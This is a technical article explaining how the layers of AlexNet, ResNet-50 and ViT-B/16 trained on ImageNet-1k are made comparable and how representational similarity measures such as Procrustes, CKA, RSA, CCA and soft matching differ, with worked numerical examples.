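# Layer-by-layer similarity of AlexNet, ResNet and Vision Transformer models trained on ImageNet-1k

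## The three architectures and how their layers are made comparable

AlexNet, ResNet and the Vision Transformer (ViT) are three neural network designs for recognising what a photograph shows. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton introduced AlexNet in 2012, a group at Microsoft Research introduced ResNet in 2015, and a group at Google introduced ViT in 2020. Each network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The last layer produces a score for every possible class, and the outputs of the earlier layers are the network's intermediate representations of the image. Researchers compare these representations layer by layer to learn whether networks that process images differently compute similar things, and at which layers they differ.

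The comparison takes some preparation because layers in different networks have different shapes, and networks downloaded under the same name were often trained on different images.

### ImageNet-1k

All three models are trained on a task from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs arranged by the noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. For an annual competition, the organisers chose a fixed subset of 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines. Each photograph has exactly one label.

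The 2012 edition of this subset is now called ImageNet-1k. It has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that "trained on ImageNet" usually refers to this edition, and that its classes are a skewed sample of the full hierarchy, with 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Any network that does well on ImageNet-1k must therefore tell many similar dogs apart, whatever its architecture, and this may account for some of the similarity between networks.

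### One photograph through three networks

In torchvision, the image package of the PyTorch software library, all three networks take as input a colour photograph cropped to 224×224 pixels.

AlexNet begins with a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes at each position how well the pixels underneath match it. The results for one filter form a map, or channel. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*, the first layer has 64 filters of 11×11 pixels that move four pixels at a time, which gives 64 channels on a 55×55 grid. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid to 27×27. The second convolution produces 192 channels, another pooling step shrinks the grid to 13×13, and three more convolutions produce 384, 256 and 256 channels. After a last pooling step, the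 resulting 6×6×256 = 9,216 numbers pass through three fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect its value. Calculated from the filter sizes and strides, it is 11 pixels wide in AlexNet's first convolution, 51 in the second and 163 in the fifth. It covers the whole image only in the fully connected layers.

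ResNet-50 is also convolutional, but it has 50 layers with weights. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had found that simply stacking more layers made a network worse: a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one, even on its training images. Their remedy was the skip connection, a path that adds the input of a block of layers to its output:

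y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is what the block's convolutions compute, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. ResNet-50 starts with one convolution and a pooling step, which reduce the grid to 56×56. Sixteen of these blocks follow, each with three convolutions, in four stages of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. The grid shrinks from stage to stage (56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7) while the number of channels grows (256, 512, 1,024, 2,048). The network then averages each channel over the 49 remaining positions and classifies the image from the resulting 2,048 numbers.

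Within a ResNet stage, each block has a skip connection that adds a copy of its input to a learned correction. He and colleagues found that these corrections were generally small, so neighbouring blocks should look alike under almost any measure, partly because of the architecture.

ViT uses almost no convolution. The ViT-B/16 model from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into 14×14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers. It puts one extra token in front, the CLS token, which starts out the same for every image. It also adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. Each block applies self-attention, then a small two-layer network that processes each token separately, with a skip connection around each step.

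Tokens exchange information through self-attention. The network computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from each token. For token i, it takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key of every token j, divides by √d (where d is the length of the vectors), and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. The new content of token i is the weighted sum of all the value vectors. Each block of ViT-B/16 does this in 12 parallel "heads" with d = 64. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer* shows that, after the last block, the classifier uses only the CLS token and not the other 196 tokens.

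A ViT token has no fixed receptive field. Even in the first block it can draw on any part of the image, though whether it does so depends on training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information, and found that some heads in the lowest layers covered most of the image while others stayed local. In a convolutional network, locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image are built into each convolution, whereas ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data.

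### From a layer to a table of images by units

To compare two layers, researchers show both networks the same N images and write each layer's output as a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit. *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), defines a representation as this N×D matrix and a similarity measure as a function that takes two such matrices and returns one number. The rows must refer to the same images in the same order, but the number of columns D may differ between the layers.

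The table for a fully connected layer has one column per unit, so AlexNet's sixth layer has 4,096 columns. Convolutional layers and ViT blocks produce a value for every channel at every position, and the simplest option is to flatten them, giving each combination of channel and position its own column.

| Layer | Positions × channels | Columns when flattened | Columns after averaging over positions |
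|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, first convolution | 55×55 × 64 | 193,600 | 64 |
| AlexNet, last convolution | 13×13 × 256 | 43,264 | 256 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 1 | 56×56 × 256 | 802,816 | 256 |
| ResNet-50, end of stage 4 | 7×7 × 2,048 | 100,352 | 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16, any block | 197 × 768 | 151,296 | 768 |

Flattened tables are large. For 10,000 images, the table for the first stage of ResNet-50 takes up about 32 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Flattening also preserves position, so two photographs of the same dog can get very different rows if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

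Spatial averaging removes this sensitivity by replacing each channel with its mean over the grid, which keeps how strongly a feature is present but discards its location. Keeping only the channel values at one central position takes less computation. In an early convolutional layer, those values describe only a small window in the middle of the photograph, while the central token of a ViT may already contain information from the edges.

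A ViT layer can also be reduced to the mean of its 196 patch tokens, the nearest equivalent to spatial averaging in a ResNet, or to the CLS token alone. The CLS token is the natural choice at the end of the network. It is a poor choice at the beginning because, before the first block, it is identical for all images and every row of the table is the same.

No choice of pooling is neutral, because the three networks summarise the image differently before classifying it: AlexNet flattens its last grid, ResNet averages it, and ViT uses one token, CLS. Comparing averaged ResNet channels with CLS tokens therefore mixes a difference in pooling with any difference in the features. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, flattened all layers without averaging and kept all 197 ViT tokens. To save memory while choosing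 among layers, they compressed each wide table to 4,096 columns by random projection, but they used the full table for the scores they reported. In their tests on language models, Klabunde and colleagues used both the token that feeds the classifier and the mean over all tokens. It would be sensible to test ViT both ways too, since a result that holds under only one kind of pooling may come from the pooling rather than the features.

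### Relative depth and similarity maps

Layer 5 is past the middle of an 8-layer network but near the start of a 50-layer one. Relative depth puts layers on a common scale by dividing a layer's position by the number of layers, so that 0 is the input and 1 is the output. On this scale, AlexNet's last convolution is at 5/8 ≈ 0.63, the end of ResNet-50's third stage is at 13/16 ≈ 0.81 (counting in blocks), and the sixth ViT block is at 6/12 = 0.5.

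A layer's relative depth depends on which layers are counted. Mehta and Bonner left out AlexNet's final classification layer, which moves the last convolution to 5/7 ≈ 0.71. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, also counted normalisation steps and the hidden units inside ViT's small two-layer networks as layers. Layers at the same relative depth may also draw on different amounts of the image. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, took eight layers from each of the three networks and pointed out that receptive fields grow steadily with depth in the two convolutional networks but not in ViT.

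A similarity map is a grid of scores for all pairs of layers. Comparing AlexNet's 8 layers with ViT's 12 blocks gives 96 cells, with each network's layers ordered from input to output along one side. Comparing a network with itself gives a symmetric grid with the maximum score along the diagonal, where each layer is paired with itself. A square block of high scores around the diagonal means that consecutive layers change the representation little.

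A comparison between two networks does not necessarily produce a diagonal, so it is useful to look for the best match in each row. If the best matches run straight from the input corner to the output corner, the two networks develop similar representations in the same order and at the same relative depth. If the line bends, one network develops a given representation earlier than the other, as Raghu and colleagues found for ViT and ResNet. A strip of low scores along one edge means some layers of one network have no counterpart in the other.

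Similarity scores for trained networks are best judged against an untrained baseline. Even two networks with random weights produce somewhat similar representations, because they receive the same photographs.

### What "the same training data" requires

Most studies download checkpoints, which are files of trained weights, instead of training their own networks. If a difference between layers is to be attributed to architecture, the networks should have learned from the same images and labels. This can't be assumed for ViTs. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained their best models on ImageNet-21k (14 million images in 21,000 classes) or on JFT-300M, an in-house Google collection of 303 million images. When trained on ImageNet-1k alone without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. Raghu and colleagues also used models trained on JFT-300M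 unless they stated otherwise. Klabunde and colleagues trained their ResNets from scratch but started their ViTs from ImageNet-21k weights. This difference matters little for their results because they tested one architecture at a time, but it would confound a comparison between ResNets and ViTs.

All the torchvision checkpoints below have "IMAGENET1K" in their names, but file names are an unreliable guide, so the descriptions and accuracies come from PyTorch's official documentation for *alexnet*, *resnet50* and *vit_b_16*. Accuracy is the share of validation images whose top-scoring class is correct.

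| Network | Checkpoint | Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | IMAGENET1K_V1 | Simplified version of the original recipe | 56.5% |
| ResNet-50 | IMAGENET1K_V1 | Simple recipe, close to the original results | 76.1% |
| ResNet-50 | IMAGENET1K_V2 | Torchvision's newer recipe | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | IMAGENET1K_V1 | From scratch, modified DeiT recipe | 81.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | IMAGENET1K_SWAG_E2E_V1 | SWAG weights, then all layers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | 85.3% |
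| ViT-B/16 | IMAGENET1K_SWAG_LINEAR_V1 | SWAG weights, frozen; only a new classifier trained on ImageNet-1k | 81.9% |

DeiT is a method for training ViTs without a larger dataset, and SWAG is a set of weights that Meta trained on Instagram photographs and their hashtags. In the last row's model, only the classifier was trained on ImageNet-1k. The fine-tuned SWAG model takes images of 384×384 pixels, so it has 577 tokens instead of 197, and its flattened table is almost three times as wide.

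Kamitani used the V1 checkpoint of ViT-B/16 and described it as pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but according to PyTorch's documentation, the weights were "trained from scratch". The training data for Kamitani's three networks was therefore more similar than the paper's description implies.

They still differed in training recipe, meaning the optimiser, the length of training and the random distortions applied to the images. The two ResNet-50 checkpoints have the same architecture but differ by almost five points in accuracy. V2 nearly equals ViT-B/16 in accuracy and V1 does not, so comparing V1 with ViT-B/16 also compares a weaker classifier with a stronger one. Code that requests the "best available" ResNet-50 weights currently gets V2, but these weights may differ between versions of the library, according to PyTorch. The architectures have small variants too. Torchvision's AlexNet follows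 a later paper by Krizhevsky, and its first layer has 64 filters where the 2012 paper has 96, as a forum user, Pablo, noticed in *Does AlexNet Architecture match the paper definition?*

Mehta and Bonner removed differences in training data by training an AlexNet-style network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch on the same 1,009,124 images, but each architecture had its own training recipe. The images correspond to the ImageNet competition's 2010 category set, which differs somewhat from the 2012 set. ViT was evaluated after 20 of a planned 90 epochs (passes through the data). On held-out images from the same corpus, it reached 67% accuracy, compared with 73% for ResNet-50 and 74% for the AlexNet-style network. A difference between ViT and the other two could therefore reflect unfinished training as well as architecture.

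The test images also need to be prepared consistently, because torchvision's defaults can differ even between versions of the same network. For ResNet-50, they scale the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels for V1 and 232 for V2, then cut out the central 224-pixel square. Unless the researcher overrides these defaults, the V1 network receives about 88% of the shorter side and the V2 network about 97%.

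## The measures of layer similarity

The tables of two layers can differ in ways that do not matter, such as the order of their columns. The order of the units in a trained layer depends on the random starting weights, so a measure that compared the tables column by column would find little similarity even between two networks that differed only in those weights. Every useful measure therefore ignores some changes to a table. The measures differ mainly in which changes they ignore, and this determines what a high score means.

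### Changes that leave a score the same

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, give a formal definition. A measure m is invariant to a group of changes if, for all tables X and Y and any changes f and g in the group,

m(f(X), g(Y)) = m(X, Y)

The smallest group in common use consists of reorderings of the units. Rotations and reflections form a larger group, which includes every reordering and preserves all distances between images. The group of invertible linear changes is larger still, because it also includes stretching and shearing the table. These changes alter distances but lose no information that a linear formula could recover. Most measures also ignore uniform scaling, which multiplies the whole table by one positive number, and translation, which adds a constant to a column. Centring removes translations by subtracting each column's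 mean, and the formulas below assume centred tables.

In a small example, layer X has two units and responds to four images. Layer Y is X rotated by 45 degrees, and layer Z is X with its second unit's responses multiplied by three.

| Image | X | Y (rotated) | Z (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (1, 3) |
| B | (1, −1) | (0, −√2) | (1, −3) |
| C | (−1, 1) | (0, √2) | (−1, 3) |
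| D | (−1, −1) | (−√2, 0) | (−1, −3) |

Plotted as points, the images form a square in X, the same square rotated by 45° in Y, and a 2×6 rectangle in Z. Whether Y and Z count as the same as X depends on the measure.

### Matching unit to unit

The strictest measures require each unit in one layer to have a partner in the other that responds to the same images. For layers of equal width, one-to-one matching searches for the reordering P of Y's columns that brings the tables closest together:

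d(X, Y) = min over P of ‖X − YP‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Researchers often report the average correlation between partners instead, which is easier to interpret. In the example, X's first unit correlates at 0.71 with Y's first and −0.71 with Y's second, while X's second unit correlates at 0.71 with both. The best pairing is first with first and second with second, which gives an average of (0.71 + 0.71)/2 = 0.71. Between X and Z the average is 1, because stretching a unit doesn't change its correlations. The stretch does affect the distance version, which compares raw values.

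Layers of different networks rarely have the same width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, replace the reordering with a table of fractional matches. Its entries Pᵢⱼ are non-negative, each of its rows sums to 1/D₁ and each of its columns to 1/D₂, where D₁ and D₂ are the widths of the two layers. The score is the best weighted average correlation:

s(X, Y) = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

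This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material most efficiently. Each unit of X starts with an equal share of the material, and each unit of Y ends with an equal share. When AlexNet's first layer (64 channels) is compared with the first stage of ResNet-50 (256 channels), each AlexNet channel's share is spread over the equivalent of four ResNet channels. When the two layers have the same width, the best plan is a one-to-one matching.

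A simpler approach would pair each unit with its best partner and allow partners to be reused, but this favours wide layers. Khosla and Williams give an example with two three-unit layers that have nothing in common and a six-unit layer that correlates perfectly with both. Best-partner matching gives the narrow layers a similarity of 0 to each other and 1 to the wide layer. If the wide layer consists of the two narrow ones side by side, soft matching gives each narrow layer a similarity of 0.5 to the wide layer, because half of each narrow layer has to be matched to unrelated units.

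A high matching score means that the two layers have similar unit tuning, i.e. that individual units respond to the same images. Whether it is reasonable to expect this depends on the architecture. AlexNet and ResNet apply a nonlinear function to each channel separately, which makes the individual channels preferred axes. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (Shah and Khosla, 2025) cites earlier work reporting that the token stream along a ViT's skip connections has no such axes. A low matching score between a ResNet layer and a ViT block could therefore reflect different axes rather than different content.

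### Rotating one layer onto another

Procrustes alignment allows any rotation or reflection Q, not just a reordering:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

If both tables are first scaled to have ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the Procrustes similarity:

s(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The matrix XᵀY contains the dot product of every unit of X with every unit of Y. The symbol ‖·‖∗ denotes the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions. This second formula also works for layers of different widths.

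Between X and Y, both singular values are 4 and both tables have norm √8, so s = 8/8 = 1. Between X and Z, the matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 12, and the norms are √8 and √40:

s(X, Z) = (4 + 12) / √(8 × 40) = 16/17.9 = 0.89

Rotating a shape does not change its proportions, so a high Procrustes score means that the images form the same shape in both layers, though its orientation may differ.

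*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) shows that the angle arccos(s), which is 27 degrees for X and Z, is a true distance. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so the angle between two layers is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. This is useful for comparing three architectures. If an AlexNet layer is 10 degrees from a ResNet layer, which is 10 degrees from a ViT block, then the AlexNet layer and the ViT block are at most 20 degrees apart. Raw scores from CCA, CKA and RSA do not guarantee such a bound.

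When a convolutional layer is flattened, a rotation can scramble its spatial positions without changing the measured similarity. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with toy images, where measures on flattened tables treat a coherent image and a version with shuffled pixels as equivalent. Their alternative for convolutional layers allows the grid to shift but not to be rearranged in other ways, and they found that the best shift between two trained networks was usually close to zero.

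Some papers use the name "Procrustes" for a different score. One is *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which compares 35 vision models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. It finds the best rotation and then reports the average correlation between corresponding units. For X and Z, the best rotation is no rotation, and the units correlate perfectly, so this version gives 1 instead of 0.89.

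### Comparing the images instead of the units

CKA and RSA avoid the problem of matching units. They first describe each layer by how similar it makes every pair of images, then compare the two descriptions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA to the comparison of neural networks. In its linear form, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their rows, and the score is

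CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator contains dot products between units, although CKA compares layers using the similarities between images. Kornblith and colleagues explain that multiplying the two image-by-image tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ entry by entry and adding up the results gives ‖XᵀY‖².

In the example, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 4, XᵀZ has 4 and 12, and ZᵀZ has 4 and 36. Rotation leaves all dot products between images unchanged, so CKA(X, Y) = 1. For the stretched layer,

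CKA(X, Z) = (4² + 12²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(4² + 36²)) = 160 / (5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78

CKA ignores the same changes as Procrustes (rotation, reflection, uniform scaling and translation), but unlike Procrustes, it squares the singular values. The stretched unit therefore contributes 144/160 = 90% of CKA's numerator but only 12/16 = 75% of the Procrustes numerator. In real layers, a few directions often account for most of the variance, and CKA then depends mostly on them.

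*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) gives another interpretation of CKA. Suppose a linear readout has to reproduce a target value for each image, with a penalty for large weights. CKA measures how well the best readouts from the two layers agree, on average over random targets. Layers X and Z contain the same information, but differ in how easily a readout can extract each part of it. In X, separating A and B from C and D is as easy as separating A and C from B and D. In Z, with the same penalty, the readout for the second task is nine times as strong as the readout for the first.

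Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts. Procrustes is the stricter measure in this sense, because a small average difference between readouts does not always guarantee a small Procrustes distance. It does when a layer's variance is concentrated in a few directions.

CKA also has a nonlinear form, which replaces the dot product with another measure of how close two images are. A common choice is the RBF kernel, which falls with distance at a rate set by a bandwidth. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a small bandwidth emphasises local structure. Kornblith and colleagues found that the linear and RBF versions gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one by default.

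The ordinary CKA formula overestimates similarity when there are few images. For two tables of independent random noise, each with N images and D units, the score is close to D/(N + D). With 2,048 units, this is about 0.17 for 10,000 images and 0.5 for 2,048 images. Real layers of the same width are less affected because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* explains that an unbiased estimator removes this inflation, so a score near zero means no more agreement than chance.

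### RSA and its relation to CKA

RSA comes from neuroscience. It uses dissimilarities between images instead of similarities. In their ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues write the general form as

RSA(X, Y) = s(v(Dˣ), v(Dʸ))

Dˣ is the table of dissimilarities between all pairs of images in layer X, v lists the entries on one side of the table's diagonal, and s compares the lists from the two layers. With 10,000 images, each list has almost 50 million entries.

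The result can depend heavily on the choice of both the dissimilarity and the comparison s. With squared Euclidean distance as the dissimilarity, the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD have values of 4, 4, 8, 8, 4 and 4 in X, and 36, 4, 40, 40, 4 and 36 in Z. The Pearson correlation between these lists is 0.59. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order, is 0.87. The cosine similarity, which does not subtract the mean, is 0.91.

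Centring connects RSA to CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the relation between distances and dot products:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of images i and j. Centring D means subtracting its row and column means and adding back the overall mean. The terms Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ are constant along a row or a column, so they vanish and leave −2 times the centred K. The factor −2 appears in both networks' tables and drops out of the cosine similarity. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centring and cosine similarity is therefore identical to linear CKA. For X and Z it gives 0.78.

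Without centring, RSA can be positive even when CKA is 0. Williams gives an example of two layers, with three images each, whose CKA is 0 but whose uncentred RSA is about 1/3, which he notes is the lowest possible for three points in two dimensions. He leaves open whether centring is always desirable. The equivalence between centred RSA and CKA doesn't cover versions of RSA that use rank correlation.

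It also doesn't cover the version that Wu and colleagues use, in which the dissimilarity of two images is one minus the correlation between their rows. This version is not strictly invariant to rotation, although they describe it that way, because correlating two rows requires subtracting each image's mean over the units, and a rotation changes that mean. Image A has equal values on both units in X, so its correlation with other images is undefined in X but defined in the rotated layer Y. With hundreds of units, the effect is probably small.

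A high RSA score, like a high CKA score, means that images with similar representations in one layer also tend to have similar representations in the other. Exact scores are comparable between papers only if they were computed in the same way.

### Canonical correlations

CCA goes further than CKA and ignores all invertible linear changes. It looks for a weighted sum of X's units and a weighted sum of Y's units that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, whose correlation is ρ₂, and so on until it has used up the narrower layer's D₁ dimensions. Researchers report either the mean correlation or the mean squared correlation:

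ρ̄ = (1/D₁) Σ ρᵢ  or  R² = (1/D₁) Σ ρᵢ²

These two versions give different numbers unless every ρᵢ is 0 or 1. In the example, each unit of X is a weighted sum of the units of Y, and also a weighted sum of the units of Z, so all canonical correlations are 1 and both versions give a score of 1.

Harvey and colleagues show that R², like CKA, measures agreement between linear readouts, but it penalizes the size of the output instead of the size of the weights, so a weak signal counts as much as a strong one. A high CCA score means that the same information can be read out linearly from both layers, however weakly either layer expresses it.

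Kornblith and colleagues discuss whether a similarity measure should ignore invertible linear changes to a layer's output. A fully connected layer can undo any such change in its input by adjusting its weights, so the change need not affect what the network computes. But it does affect how the network learns, because gradient descent makes the fastest progress along directions of high variance. They also found that the directions of largest variance were similar in networks trained from different seeds. A measure that ignores variance can't detect this similarity, and it gives two layers the same score whether they share only their highest-variance directions or only their lowest-variance ones.

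Width is a more practical problem. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this invariance gives the same result for all layers with at least as many independent units as images. In the four-image example, a third independent unit in each layer would raise the CCA score to 1 for any pair of layers, since three centred units can reproduce every possible pattern over four images. Many flattened layers have the same problem because they have over 100,000 columns, while the ImageNet-1k validation set has only 50,000 images. CCA is uninformative for these layers unless the researcher first reduces their width, for example by averaging over positions.

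SVCCA reduces the width of each table by keeping only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA to them. It is invariant to a linear change only if the change leaves the retained directions the same. For example, stretching the second unit of X tenfold would give it 100/101 = 99.01% of the variance, so SVCCA would drop the first unit.

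PWCCA keeps all directions but weights their correlations:

PWCCA(X, Y) = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ,  where αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

Here hᵢ is X's i-th canonical variable (the weighted sum of units from step i of CCA) and xⱼ is X's j-th unit, so a direction gets more weight if it accounts for more of X's activity. The weights come from only one of the two layers, so PWCCA(X, Y) and PWCCA(Y, X) can differ. Rotating X can also change the score, because the weights use absolute values unit by unit. Kornblith and colleagues consider invariance to rotation, invertible linear change and uniform scaling, and list PWCCA as invariant only to uniform scaling.

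Williams and colleagues use measures between these extremes. They partially whiten each table (partly equalise the variance of its directions) before a Procrustes alignment. A parameter α controls the amount of whitening, where α = 1 gives ordinary Procrustes and α = 0 gives a measure based on the mean canonical correlation.

### Predicting one layer from another

Linear predictivity fits the units of one layer as weighted sums of the units of another by linear regression. One common score is the share of variance explained:

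R²(Y → X) = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

B can be any matrix, including one that discards information. In the example, X predicts Y and Z perfectly, and they predict X perfectly, so all scores are 1.

Like PWCCA but unlike the other linear measures, this one is asymmetric by design, so the score can depend on which layer predicts the other. Suppose that a layer W contains only the first unit of X. Then X predicts W perfectly, but W explains only half of the variance in X. W explains 4/40 = 10% of the variance in Z, because Z's second unit is much larger. An invertible linear change to the predicting layer does not affect the score, but the same change to the predicted layer can. A high score means that the predicted layer's content can be recovered linearly from the predicting layer, which may also contain much else.

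Wu and colleagues report the average correlation between predicted and actual units instead of R². They calculate it by five-fold cross-validation, which fits the weights on four fifths of the images and tests them on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. Testing on held-out images is essential for wide layers because a regression with more units than images can fit its training data perfectly, even if the two layers are unrelated. Stitching also passes one layer's output through a trained adapter, but its score is the accuracy of the combined network.

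A similarity measure is not useful if it is unaffected by too many kinds of change. Mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, is unaffected by any invertible change, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues consider it unhelpful because, in a network whose layers are all invertible, any two layers have the same mutual information, even though the later layers may have reorganised the image completely.

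### Comparing nearest neighbours

Information imbalance is flexible in another way. It uses only the order of distances and requires no linear relation at all. Glielmo, Zeni and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the information content of distance measures*, developed it for data in general. For each image, they find the nearest neighbour in layer X and look up that neighbour's rank in layer Y, where rank 1 means the nearest image, rank 2 the second nearest, and so on. The imbalance is the average rank, scaled by the number of images N:

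Δ(X → Y) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in Y of the nearest neighbour in X

If the nearest neighbours agree for every image, the average rank is 1 and Δ is 2/N, which is close to 0 for a large N. If the layers are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. Low values therefore mean high similarity, unlike in the other scores. The four-image example is too small for this measure, because Δ cannot fall below 0.5 and each image in X has two equally near neighbours. It does show that stretching can change how neighbours rank. Image A is equally close to B and C in X, but in Z its distance is 2 from C and 6 from B.

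Δ(X → Y) can differ from Δ(Y → X). Glielmo and colleagues illustrate this with points on a noisy curve, where the vertical coordinate determines the horizontal one but not the reverse. For one of these points, the nearest neighbour by vertical distance was 7th by horizontal distance, while the nearest by horizontal distance was 35th by vertical distance. Comparing the two values can show whether two layers are equivalent, whether they are unrelated, whether they share some information but each also has its own, or whether one contains the information in the other.

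In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) applied the measure to layers of vision models, using 10,000 images per comparison. They chose it because short distances are more reliable than long ones in spaces with many dimensions. It is also robust to nonlinear distortions that would lower a linear score, if they preserve the order of neighbours. However, it reveals little about the larger arrangement. For example, every dog image could have the same nearest neighbour in two layers, even if dogs as a group are closer to cats in one layer and to wolves in the other.

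### What "similar" means in each case

The table gives the scores for the example, with the measures ordered roughly from strict to flexible. It leaves out information imbalance because four images are too few for that measure.

| Measure | Changes ignored | Rotated (X, Y) | Stretched (X, Z) | A high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one or soft matching, as a correlation | Order of units, positive scaling of each unit | 0.71 | 1 | Same unit tuning |
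| Procrustes similarity | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.89 | Same geometry |
| Linear CKA, or centred RSA with squared distances | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.78 | Same geometry, mainly in the strongest directions |
| SVCCA | Linear changes that keep the retained directions | 1 | 1 | Same linearly readable information in the main directions |
| CCA | All invertible linear changes | 1 | 1 | Same linearly readable information |
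| Linear predictivity | All invertible linear changes to the predicting layer | 1 | 1 | One layer's information is linearly readable from the other |

Unit matching rates layer X as more similar to Z than to Y, Procrustes and CKA rate it as more similar to Y, and CCA rates it as equally similar to both. None of these results is wrong, because each measure ignores different changes. A statement such as "AlexNet's last convolution resembles the sixth ViT block" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which changes are ignored.

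The ordering is not perfect either, since matching by correlation ignores a stretch that Procrustes detects. Kornblith and colleagues show that no measure can ignore both rotations of the layer and stretches of single units but be strict otherwise. Every invertible linear change combines a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (with reflections where necessary), so a measure that ignores both rotations and stretches ignores every such change and has the same problem with wide layers as CCA.

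Using several measures together can narrow down how two layers differ. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) fit one layer's activations Y to another's, X, by minimising ‖X − YM‖ under three conditions. They first restrict M to a reordering (or a soft matching if the widths differ), then to a rotation or reflection, and finally leave it unrestricted. If the similarity score rises sharply at the second step, the layers share a geometry but have different axes. If it rises only at the third, they contain similar information in different proportions. How reliably the measures recover known relationships has to be tested separately.

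### Pairing the layers of two networks

Researchers usually turn a similarity map into a correspondence between two networks by matching each layer of the first network to the most similar layer of the second. Shah and Khosla point out several weaknesses of this method: many layers can be matched to the same layer while others are left unmatched, the result depends on which network comes first, and there is no single score for the two networks as a whole.

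Two small networks with made-up costs, where lower means more similar, show the problem:

| | Layer B1 | Layer B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Layer A2 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Matching layers from network A to network B pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. Matching from B to A pairs B1 with A1 and B2 with A2, a sensible correspondence that the first direction missed.

Shah and Khosla's alternative, multi-level optimal transport, uses soft matching twice, first for units and then for layers. For a network with L layers and another with M layers, it works as follows:

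1. For every pair of layers (ℓ, m), calculate the correlation distance between each unit of layer ℓ and each unit of layer m.
2. Find the soft matching Q of units with the lowest total distance. This minimum is the cost Cₗₘ of pairing the two layers. Repeating the procedure for all pairs fills an L×M table of costs.
3. Find the soft matching P of layers that minimises Σ PₗₘCₗₘ. Each layer of the first network has to send out exactly 1/L of the material, and each layer of the second has to receive exactly 1/M.
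4. Reconstruct each layer of the first network from the layers matched to it, using P to weight the layers and Q to translate between units: X̂ₗ = L Σₘ Pₗₘ Yₘ Qₗₘᵀ.
5. On held-out images, correlate each reconstructed unit with the original. The average over units is the layer's score, and the average over layers is the score for the pair of networks.

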